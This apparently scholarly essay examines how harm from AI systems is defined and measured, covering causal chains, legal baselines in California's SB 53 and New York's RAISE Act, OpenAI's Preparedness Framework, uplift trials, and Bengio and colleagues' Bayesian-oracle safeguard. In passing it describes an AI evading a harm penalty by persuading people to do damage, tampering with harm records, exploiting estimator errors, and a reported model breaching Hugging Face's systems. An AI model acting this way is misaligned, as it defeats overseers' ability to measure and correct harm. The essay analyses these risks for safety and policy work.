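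A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). They include the Raines' suit, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four as alleging a breach of the state's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That offence can lead to a death only through the victim's own act, so the legislature evidently thought other people can remain responsible despite such an act. Field's *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (2026) reports that in November, in cases about a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it does not share psychotherapists' duty to warn the authorities of credible threats. Causation still appears undecided in all the pending cases.

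### Ten links

Now suppose an act injures someone only if a chain of ten decisions follows it. We know only that each decision has a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, given the earlier ones. The probability of the injury is then between 0.8¹⁰, which is about 0.11, and 0.95¹⁰, which is about 0.60. The upper limit is about 1.2 times the lower one for each decision, but about 5.6 times for the whole chain. With twenty decisions, it would be about 31 times.

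Errors can partly cancel. If each probability is equally likely to be anywhere in its range and the errors are unrelated, the total will lie between about 0.19 and 0.35 in 95% of cases. But errors about people are often related. Someone who misjudges how easily people follow advice will probably err in the same direction at every link, which could put the total near either end of the full range.

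Harm also requires a comparison. Suppose the injury would happen with probability 0.3 without the act, and that the ten-link chain is the only way it can happen once the act is done. The act then changes the probability by somewhere between −0.19 and +0.30, so we don't know whether it makes the injury more or less likely.

People also respond to each other. Suppose Alice robs Bob only if Eve doesn't, and Eve robs him only if Alice doesn't. If A is 1 when Alice robs him and V is 1 when Eve does, the equations are A := 1 − V and V := 1 − A. These have two solutions, one with each woman as the thief, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs. Richens et al. and Beckers et al. both exclude such loops. A modeller can remove the loop by using separate variables for what each woman does at each moment, but that makes the chain longer.

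### The bandit's mercy

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman argues that many ordinary acts have enormous unforeseeable effects, because they change who meets whom and when people conceive children, and those children change other people's lives in turn. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total, so he concludes that we can't judge acts by their overall consequences.

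Definitions of harm disagree about whether the bandit harmed Hitler's victims. If he had killed the woman, different people would have met and had children over the next twenty centuries or so, and almost nobody who was alive in 1940 would have existed. The counterfactual account therefore implies that he harmed few or none of the victims, for the same reason that Owen's mother did not harm Owen. Harman's but-for test implies that he harmed all of them, because their deaths would not have happened if he had killed her.

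In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves answers part of Lenman's argument. When you help someone across a road, you may delay a driver and so change which child he later conceives. But you have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if you help than if you don't, so these possibilities balance and the foreseeable benefit can decide the matter. She calls this *simple* cluelessness. In cases of *complex* cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is giving money to distribute bed nets against malaria, which saves children but may also affect population size and much else. These unforeseen effects don't cancel, and assigning them equal weight would be arbitrary.

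### Where to stop counting

Anyone measuring harm has to stop tracing consequences somewhere, and one option is to stop at other people's free choices, as Hart and Honoré suggest for causation. Suppose Bob is hiding from Eve, who wants to kill him. Alice tells Eve where he is, and Eve freely kills him. Under this rule, Alice did Bob no harm. Hart and Honoré could still hold Alice liable for giving Eve the opportunity, but then the harm has to be counted under a different category. The rule would also be dangerous for a machine penalized for harm, because the machine could avoid the penalty by persuading a person to do the damage.

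Counting only what is foreseeable still includes Alice's betrayal, but it excludes too much elsewhere. Suppose a newspaper prints a photograph of a street party. A woman in the background has fled a violent husband, which nobody at the paper could have known. He recognises the street and attacks her. Publishing the photograph harmed her, even if the editor did nothing wrong. What people can foresee also depends on how hard they look. A company that tests its chatbot only with single messages will foresee fewer dangers than one that tests long conversations. Courts deal with this by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen, which brings a norm back into the calculation.

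A third possibility is to discount effects by how uncertain they are. If that means multiplying each effect by its probability, the result is just expected harm, which still includes every later effect. Excluding some of them would require ignoring effects whose probabilities are too vague. Suppose a factory skips a safety test on a valve, and ten decisions by buyers, inspectors and operators stand between the valve and an explosion that would kill 1,000 people. If the chance of an explosion is between 0.107 and 0.60, and the test would have reduced it to zero, skipping the test causes at least 107 expected deaths. A rule that ignored these deaths because the range is wide would treat the skipped test as less harmful than a bruise. Using the lower limit of the range instead would work for the valve, but it would record no harm in the earlier case with a baseline of 0.3, where the act might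 just as well raise the risk of injury by 30 percentage points.

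## Baselines in AI law and safety policy: information that is already public

Suppose a man who wants to kill strangers asks an AI model for information that he could also have found in a public library. The model answers, and he kills 60 people. On the counterfactual account, whether the answer harmed them depends on whether he would otherwise have gone to the library, which nobody may ever find out. California and New York have passed laws that cover such cases before they happen, and AI companies have written safety policies for them. These laws and policies all need a baseline, but they use different ones.

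### California's definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risk* and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore determines what these companies have to plan for and report, but not what they owe to victims.

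A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of these things:

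- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The thresholds count victims without subtracting those who would have died anyway, so in this respect the definition is non-comparative. Because the victims must come from one incident, 60 separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not reach the threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a committee of the California State Assembly.

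The causal test is material contribution, which the law doesn't define. In ordinary usage, this test is easier to meet than the but-for test. For example, a model that corrects the errors in an attacker's plan contributes to the attack even if an accomplice would otherwise have corrected them.

A risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A *foundation model* is any AI model trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks, so the term includes small models as well as frontier ones. The baseline is therefore what people can find without such models. It isn't fixed to a date, so it changes as people publish more, but it doesn't include information available only from another company's chatbot.

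This baseline concerns what the attacker *could* have found, while the counterfactual account concerns what he *would* have done. The table compares the two for an attacker who got his information from a frontier model.

| Without the model, the attacker would have | Did the model make a difference? | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the same information in a library | No | Yes |
| Given up, although a library had the information | Yes | Yes |
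| Got it from a rival's model, the only other source | No | No |
| Got it from a friend who had never published it | No | No |
| Given up, because there was no other source | Yes | No |

The exclusion can thus apply in cases where the harm depended entirely on the model, and not apply in cases where the model made no difference. It is still useful because a company can check before release whether a library holds some piece of information, but not what an unknown attacker would do without its model.

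It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a new summary of public information. Suppose that everything the attacker needs is scattered across 300 public articles, and the model condenses it into four pages that aren't available elsewhere. The exclusion applies if "information" means single facts, but probably doesn't if the form of the whole answer matters. The exclusion also covers only information, whereas the definition covers "expert-level assistance", which could include spotting a mistake in work that the attacker describes.

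The other difficulty is copying. If somebody posts a model's answer on a public website, the website is a source other than a foundation model. Read literally, the exclusion would then apply to every model that gives the same answer, including the one that first produced it. A court could avoid this by tracing the information back to its origin, but the text does not require this.

The exclusion was not in the original bill. The California State Assembly lists it among several later exemptions, in an account of how legislators narrowed the bill. It is also not scheduled for regular review. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this requirement does not cover the definition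 of catastrophic risk.

### What happened to New York's clause on human attackers

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, at first had a separate rule for harm that runs through another person's choice. Under the bill as introduced in March 2025, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The rule didn't specify a baseline for this comparison. An attack may be much easier with the developer's model than with a library, but no easier than with a rival's model.

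The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that the legislature passed set a stricter test. Harm by a human attacker counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and different design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. The foreseeability requirement resembles the common-law test for injuries that come about through someone else's decision.

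The prevention requirement would have let developers argue from preemption. If the attacker could have switched to a rival's model, a developer might say that no safeguard on its own model would have prevented the attack. The version that passed had no exclusion for public information, but a developer could have made the same argument if the attacker could have found the information in a library.

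Neither version of the clause is in the final law. City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to SB 53. She signed the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027. It replaces the earlier text and uses California's thresholds, its phrase "materially contribute" and its exclusion for public information. The new definitions don't mention intervening human actors.

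One related provision remains, which allows a large developer to assert that another person, entity or factor is responsible for an alleged harm. The version that the legislature first passed also contained this provision, so it was not added to replace the clause that legislators removed. The provision does not specify when that argument succeeds.

Removing the clause widened the definition, since harm through a human attacker no longer has to pass an extra test. But the definition now has less effect, because the final law dropped the earlier version's ban on developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 53, the final law mainly requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents. It gives victims no right to sue for violations, so they have to rely on other law, where causation is still in dispute.

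### A baseline fixed at 2021

Companies also set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High level, and also during development if the model reaches the Critical level. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

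| | Size of the harm | What the model's help is compared with | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Public sources other than foundation models | Materially contributes |
| RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 people, or at least $1 billion | Not stated | Causes or materially enables, with extra conditions for human attackers |
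| OpenAI, High level for biological and chemical threats | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools available in 2021 | Gives meaningful counterfactual assistance |

The 2021 baseline excludes later chatbots, including OpenAI's own. Suppose, for example, that 5% of novices could complete some dangerous project with the tools of 2021. A company releases three models in turn, and competitors match each one before the next comes out. The company then releases a small, cheap model that is weaker than what everyone already has. It requires safeguards when a model raises the success rate by at least 8 percentage points.

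| Release | Success with the best tools already available | Success with the new model | Gain over 2021 | Gain over the best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Second model | 10% | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Third model | 15% | 20% | 15 points | 5 points |
| Small model | 20% | 14% | 9 points | None |

With the fixed baseline, the company must protect every model from the second onwards. With the moving baseline, it never has to protect any, even though success rises from 5% to 20%. Each release looks minor because the baseline has moved, as it did with the tuberculosis treatments.

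Under the fixed date, the small model needs safeguards even if attackers can use something better for free. In that case the safeguards protect nobody, and they inconvenience students and researchers. This problem will affect more models the longer the date stays fixed. A fixed baseline measures how much the danger has increased since 2021, while a moving one measures how much a single release adds. A company deciding whether to release one model needs the second figure, but if every company uses only that figure, nobody is responsible for the total increase.

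OpenAI's 2021 date is also open to interpretation. OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people can't currently bring about the outcome using existing tools other than frontier AI. In this requirement, OpenAI gives 2021 only as an example of when those tools might date from. Someone could therefore compare a model with today's tools, excluding frontier AI, which would be close to California's baseline.

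The framework uses different baselines for different risks. For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI compares its researchers' output with what they could do in 2024. If the baseline moved each year, researchers would be compared with colleagues who already had the previous year's AI assistant, so a company could speed up every year and still record only a modest gain. At the Critical level, developing a new generation of models would have to take one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

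A model reaches the High level for cyberattacks if it removes "existing bottlenecks", but the definition doesn't say as of what date they must exist. If attackers have already overcome those bottlenecks with a rival's model, it is unclear whether a later model counts as removing them. For biological threats, a model can reach the Critical level by carrying out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. That test has no baseline, so the result would be the same even if rival models already had this ability.

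These thresholds may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices fit legal requirements such as SB 53. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, OpenAI had concluded that its upcoming system Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had also breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems by then.

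### When a competitor has already released it

Some safety policies let a company relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a comparable system. The reasoning relies on *marginal risk*, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, and OpenAI's framework has a section on it. This is a real-world case of preemption, because an attacker who uses one company's model doesn't need the other's, just as Nick had no reason to rob Bob once Mara had done it.

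Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Of every 100 attackers, 5 succeed without AI and 10 succeed with either model if it has no safeguards. Alder releases its model without safeguards. If the same attackers would succeed with either model, Birch adds no successful attacks by doing the same.

The argument for letting Birch relax its safeguards is that they would have drawbacks and no benefit. They would sometimes block honest users, and some of those users would move to Alder, the less careful company. If Birch lost enough business, it would also have less influence on how the industry treats safety. On the counterfactual account, Birch harms nobody by relaxing its safeguards.

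But once both models are available, Alder can use the same argument. If it added safeguards, attackers would switch to Birch, so leaving them off adds no successful attacks. Each company's contribution is zero, yet 5 more attackers in every 100 succeed than if neither had released an unprotected model. Neil Feit's principle of plural harm fits this case well, since the two releases together make the difference, but it doesn't determine what either company should do on its own.

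The calculation also assumes that the models are perfect substitutes. If each model helps 5 attackers whom the other can't help, then 15 succeed when both are available, and Birch's release adds as many successful attackers as Alder's did. Birch would need good evidence to rule this out, and it has a commercial incentive to conclude that it has such evidence.

The argument for relaxing safeguards is much stronger if Alder has published its model for anyone to download, because Alder can't take the model back and the baseline won't return to what it was. If Alder instead runs the model on its own computers, it can add safeguards next week, and Birch's model will then be the only unprotected one.

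A promise to remain stricter than the competitor would stop the two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but the least careful developer would still set the baseline for everyone else. The argument from marginal risk can be correct about a single release, but if every company adopts it as a standing policy, it removes any company's reason to restore safeguards first.

California's exclusion doesn't help Birch, because Alder's model, as a foundation model, doesn't count as a public source. Birch would still have to treat the risk as catastrophic if it met the rest of the definition. California also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. But a company that relaxes its safeguards under a clause already in its framework could argue that it hasn't changed the framework.

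### Measuring uplift

*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with a stated set of other resources. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of uplift from mid-2025 AI models, with 153 novices. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success with AI would have made the groups almost equal. A standard 95% interval for the effect runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The possible drop exceeds 6.6 points because the internet-only rate is also uncertain. At the upper end, AI would have doubled the success rate. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, but not against an effect large enough to matter for safety policy. Researchers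 would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

As in the drug trials, the averages can't show how many individuals AI enabled, which could be anywhere from none to all of the 5.2% who succeeded with it. For a safety policy, the people AI enables matter, and other people's failures don't offset their successes. If AI helps only the one novice in 50 who knows how to question it, the average rises by at most 2 percentage points, far too little for this trial to detect. A completion rate also doesn't distinguish someone who fails at the last step from someone who fails at the first.

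Even so, an experiment like this can measure how much a model helps people use public information, which SB 53's exclusion leaves out. The comparison group could use the whole internet, so any gain from AI would have been a gain over what was already public. A large gain would show that a model can make people more dangerous by helping them use what they could already read.

The result also depends on what the comparison group may use. The internet of 2025 differs slightly from the tools available in 2021, because people have kept publishing and many search engines now add AI answers, which researchers would have to block. To apply a moving baseline, researchers would also have to give the comparison group the competitors' models. Two equally capable models would then each show an uplift close to zero, even if each tripled what a novice could do with the internet alone.

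## Facts, evidence and whose model counts: the doctor with three drugs

A company deciding whether to release an AI model has to estimate what people will do with it. If its tests find no danger and an attacker then succeeds with the model's help, one can judge the release by the tests or by the attack. Philosophers often discuss this choice using a medical case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor can give her patient one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his condition but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which.

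A complete cure is worth 1 to the patient and death is worth 0. Without treatment he stays at 0.5, and drug A would bring him to 0.8. B and C are equally likely to be the cure, so each has an expected utility of 0.5, and the doctor should clearly give him A.

The table uses Richens and colleagues' formula, with no treatment as the default. The drug that kills leaves the patient 0.5 worse off, so the expected harm of B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

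| Drug | Expected harm on the doctor's evidence | Harm if B is the cure | Harm if C is the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

If B is in fact the cure, giving it harms nobody and makes the patient 0.5 better off. The harm from B is either 0 or 0.5, so no patient can suffer a harm of 0.25.

### Wrong by the facts or by the evidence

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that the agent's beliefs are true, and in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that what her evidence gives her decisive reason to believe is true.

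Suppose B is the cure, and the doctor gives it on a hunch. Her choice is right given the facts and her own beliefs, but wrong given her evidence, which supports B no more than C. If she gives A instead, her choice is right given her evidence but wrong given the facts, because B would have cured the patient.

Michael Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2008) that what we ought to do depends on the evidence. The doctor *knows* that A is not the best drug, since one of B and C would do more for her patient. If she were obliged to do what is in fact best, she would know that giving A was wrong, yet any conscientious doctor would give it. Zimmerman had earlier defended the fact-relative view but changed his mind because of Jackson's case.

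Peter Graham replied in 2010 that conscientious people care how serious a wrong is. Giving A is certain to be a small wrong, because it leaves the patient 0.2 worse off than the cure would, while giving B has an even chance of being a terrible one. A doctor can knowingly accept the small wrong to avoid risking the terrible one. This answers the objection to the fact-relative view, but Graham's doctor still has to weigh outcomes by their probability on her evidence, so she makes the same choice as Zimmerman's doctor.

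### Can a risk be a harm?

Zimmerman and Graham disagree about wrongness, but harm might depend on evidence too, if exposing someone to a risk is itself a way of harming him. Suppose the doctor gives B and the patient recovers without ever learning about the gamble. Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that people who impose risks harm their victims even when nothing bad follows. John Oberdiek explains the harm as a loss of options. If someone sets a trap beside a path, a walker who never steps in it has still lost a safe route he might have taken.

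Jackson's case is difficult for this view because the chemistry of the two drugs determines which one kills. If B is the cure, the patient was never in danger from it, and the probability of one half describes only the doctor's ignorance. A pharmacist who knew which bottle was which would have put the risk at zero. If the risk is a harm, the same injection harmed the patient relative to the doctor's evidence but not relative to the pharmacist's. Thomas Rowe (2021) objects more generally that a risk can't interfere with a person's interests in the way a harm must.

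Counting the risk as a harm can also make the total harm exceed what the patient had to lose. If B kills him, he loses 0.5, and adding 0.25 for the risk brings the total to 0.75.

People who know about a risk can suffer from worry, or pay for insurance and precautions, but these are ordinary harms. The cured patient can complain that the doctor gambled with his life, but that complaint is about being wronged rather than harmed. The reverse case supports the view that harm depends on the facts. If a doctor has excellent evidence that B is the cure and it kills her patient, she did nothing wrong given her evidence, but it would be absurd to tell his family that he wasn't harmed. On this view, expected harm is an estimate of harm based on somebody's evidence. The view that risk is itself a harm is more plausible when the outcome really is a matter of chance, because the risk then doesn't depend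 on what anyone knows.

### The system's model and the overseer's

If an AI system chooses the drug, the causal model in the formula could be the system's own, its overseer's, or one based on the best available evidence. After the event, one could also judge by the facts.

Suppose the system has read a delivery record and is certain that B is the cure. Under its model, the expected harm of B is 0. Its overseer hasn't seen the record, so under her model the expected harm is 0.25. They can settle the disagreement by examining the record or testing the drug. They can also agree in advance on how sure the system must be to choose B. If it only maximises expected utility, it should prefer B to A when it is more than 80% sure that B is the cure. If it also subtracts twice the expected harm, it has to be more than 90% sure.

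No amount of testing would settle other disagreements. In the trial where 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the system might have a model in which the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, while the overseer has one in which everyone who dies after treatment would have lived without it.

| | The system's model | The overseer's model |
|---|---|---|
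| Survival without treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Survival with treatment | 80% | 80% |
| Expected harm of treatment | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score for treatment, minus twice the expected harm | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score for no treatment | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The system treats the patient and the overseer would not, although they agree on every survival rate and on how much harm matters. Treating more patients won't settle the disagreement, because their models predict the same results.

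Using the system's model makes sense when the system has more information than its supervisors. But if that model leaves out the possibility that a drug is poisonous, the system will predict no harm from it. And if designers calculate the penalty for harm from the system's own model, training may select for models that underestimate harm. The overseer's model avoids this problem because the system can't change it, but her ignorance can also hurt the patient. If the delivery record is accurate, insisting on A leaves the patient 0.2 worse off than B would have.

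For the two bottles, the best answer is to pool the evidence, so the system has to show the overseer the record. The treatment has no such record, so somebody has to choose an assumption about people who will never be identified. There is a good case for leaving that choice to someone accountable for the result. Parfit's distinctions don't quite cover cases where one agent acts and another's beliefs set the standard.

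### What behaviour reveals

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt work out how much an overseer can learn about the system's model by watching what it does. They assume that the system acts as if it were maximising expected utility in an internal causal model, and that observers can see its decisions, their outcomes and the utility. They also assume *grounding*, which means that the system's beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in the environment where people observe it.

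In the trial, a grounded system believes that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, so it must believe that the treatment harms between 0 and 20% of patients. The system's model and the overseer's give the two ends of this range, so no one can tell which model the system uses by watching it. The theorem as printed gives a range of 30% to 50%, which can't be right under the paper's definition of harm because only 20% of treated patients die. The printed formula gives bounds on the share of patients who would survive with or without treatment. Subtracting that share from the 50% who survive untreated gives the correct range.

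A trial allows the same range for the *actual* harm. The range comes only from the outcomes. A system that maximises expected utility chooses the same way whatever it believes about who would have lived, so its choices can't reveal that belief. They would be informative if the overseer knew that the system subtracted twice the expected harm from the expected utility. If such a system withheld the treatment, the overseer could infer that it expected the treatment to harm more than 15% of patients.

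A system's behaviour reveals even less about whether its decisions are fair according to its own model. The paper defines fairness by asking whether someone from one group would have done equally well as a member of another. If 70% of the first group do well, the system's model could imply that changing their group would have lowered that figure by as much as 70 percentage points or raised it by as much as 30. This range always includes zero and is always 100 points wide. Behaviour reveals more about harm because observers see results both with and without treatment, whereas nobody observes what happens when a person's group changes.

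Predictions about new situations can fail for the same reason. In one of the paper's examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and patients' outcomes also depend on their blood pressure. Two internal models match everything observers have seen. Then the patients start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under the first model, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time. Under the second, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time, so the system would choose treatment 0 instead.

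Loosening the assumptions widens the ranges. If the system has learned to pursue a goal of its own and observers know nothing about how that goal relates to the utility they measure, they can infer nothing about the system's choices in new situations.

### Causal models that capable agents must have

Perhaps a sufficiently capable system will have the right model anyway. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To judge the patients' risks without retraining, she needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The proof also gives a way to extract the model. An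 observer mixes two changes in varying proportions, finds the proportion at which the agent switches to another decision, and uses such switching points to calculate the strength of the causal links.

Richens and Everitt point out that people have used causal models to define harm, and say their result shows that capable agents must have models that can support such methods. That claim goes further than their theorem, which covers every question about the effects of interventions, the second of Pearl's three levels. Counterfactual harm belongs to the third. The theorem also applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

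*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches the same level with weaker assumptions and for actions that do change the environment. The agent only has to perform well on average, and its choices may be partly random. The proof uses bets, and one adapted to the trial might be on whether more than *k* of the next 100 treated patients will survive. An agent that knows the survival rate is 80% will bet "more" when *k* is well below 80 and "not more" when it is well above, so an observer can infer the agent's estimate from the value of *k* at which it switches. Longer series of attempts give more precise estimates.

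An agent could place all these bets perfectly using either the system's model or the overseer's. Nayebi proves that, in general, even knowing exactly what each action does on average doesn't determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. The exception is when nothing is left to chance and the agent sees everything relevant. For example, if the agent could see who was allergic to a drug and who would recover without it, and nothing else mattered, it would know whom the drug would kill.

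An agent has no reason to learn a distinction that its training never tests. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities may require different degrees of causal knowledge, but leaves open how much each one needs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a model can generate a plausible future for each action and still get counterfactuals wrong if it doesn't hold the background conditions fixed, as Pearl's procedure does. The paper recommends training on pairs of simulations that share these conditions, which would teach an agent to make the right kind of comparison. But whoever wrote the simulator would have decided how many of the patients who die with treatment would have lived without it.

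### The most cautious plausible theory

A designer can consider every model that fits the evidence, instead of choosing one, and use the highest estimate of harm. For the treatment, that is the overseer's figure of 0.2, so the system would withhold the treatment, as she would. The designer has to trust that the true model is among those considered.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the evidence to narrow the list of theories. It compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is true. If the member who holds the true theory is in the minority, a majority vote can approve a disastrous act. Listening to whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it lets a member with an implausible theory block any act. The paper therefore weights each theory by how well it fits the data and ignores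 those that have become too implausible.

The method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on a shortlist if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The system refuses any act whose probability of harm exceeds a chosen limit under some theory on the shortlist. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory never leaves the shortlist. As long as the true theory is on the shortlist, the highest estimate of harm from the theories there is at least the true probability of harm.

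In Jackson's case this rule permits A and rejects both B and C, because B is certain to kill under one theory and C under the other, and each theory has probability one half. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Suppose the designer sets it at 0.02, and new evidence makes it 95% likely that B is the cure. Averaged over the two theories, the risk of death from B is now 5%, but the rule still treats it as 100% until the probability that B kills falls below 2%. In a more realistic problem, the true theory might start with a probability of one in a million. The designer would then need a far smaller α, and many more theories that predict harm would stay on the list.

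Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated gambling game with ten options, where any payout above a threshold causes a fatal explosion. When α was close to 0, the rule refused almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, the rule refused little and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging the risk over all the theories. Even a rule that used the true probabilities led to many deaths when it allowed a risk of up to 10% at each step, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

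The guarantee requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. The method does not define harm and needs only a yes-or-no event with that name. If that event is a death that would not have happened without treatment, the system's model and the overseer's predict the same data, so no data can change their relative probabilities. If both are on the list of theories at the start, both stay on it. A rule with a 10% limit on the probability of harm would refuse the treatment even after a million patients, because the probability is 20% under the overseer's theory.

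Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records. The theory that harm has occurred and the theory that somebody has recorded harm fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate. If the system tampers with the records, the data will then fit the wrong theory better. They suggest treating tampering as harmful. The system will probably still be considering both theories before it first tries to tamper, so it can refuse to do so.

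They list several unsolved problems in turning the theory into a working safeguard. Nobody has shown how to limit its excess caution or calculate the probabilities efficiently in a complex world. A neural network that estimates these probabilities will make errors, which an agent could learn to exploit.

This work belongs to a larger programme that David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Bengio and colleagues summarise the programme as having three parts: a world model, which may be a range of weighted theories; a specification of what counts as unacceptable; and a verifier that checks whether an act or policy violates the specification. They say it is still an open question whether the programme can succeed.

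A verifier's proof holds only for the world model it uses. Suppose the specification forbids treatments that kill more than 10% of patients who would otherwise have lived. The verifier can validly prove that the treatment is acceptable under the system's model and unacceptable under the overseer's. Requiring at least 75% of patients to survive would avoid the conflict, because both models predict that 80% will, but the specification would no longer be about counterfactual harm.

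### Rules about acts

A designer could also give the system a list of permitted acts instead of having it estimate harm. A hospital might allow it to give only drugs whose identity a pharmacist has confirmed. If the pharmacist has confirmed A but can't tell B from C, the system may give only A. The system then reaches the right answer in Jackson's case without using probabilities, and the overseer can read the log to check that it followed the rule.

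Whoever wrote the rule has already done the modelling, because they had to judge that unidentified drugs do more damage than good. One advantage is that the rule's author can take months over the question, consult other people and publish the reasons, while a system at a bedside may have seconds. Another is that researchers can compare wards that follow the rule with wards that don't, which would show its effect on average survival.

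When a rule is about acts, its verbs determine how much modelling the system still has to do. The system can follow a rule against injecting a drug by checking the command it is about to send, but to obey "Do not poison anyone" it has to predict what the injection will do.

A rule can also remain in force after its assumptions stop being true. Suppose the hospital has run out of A, and a patient arrives who will die without treatment. His baseline is 0 instead of 0.5. B can't leave him worse off than no treatment would, so its expected harm is 0. The rule still forbids B, even though it has an even chance of curing him. Whoever wrote the rule could add an exception for patients who would otherwise die, but to apply that exception, the system would have to predict what will happen to a patient if it does nothing.
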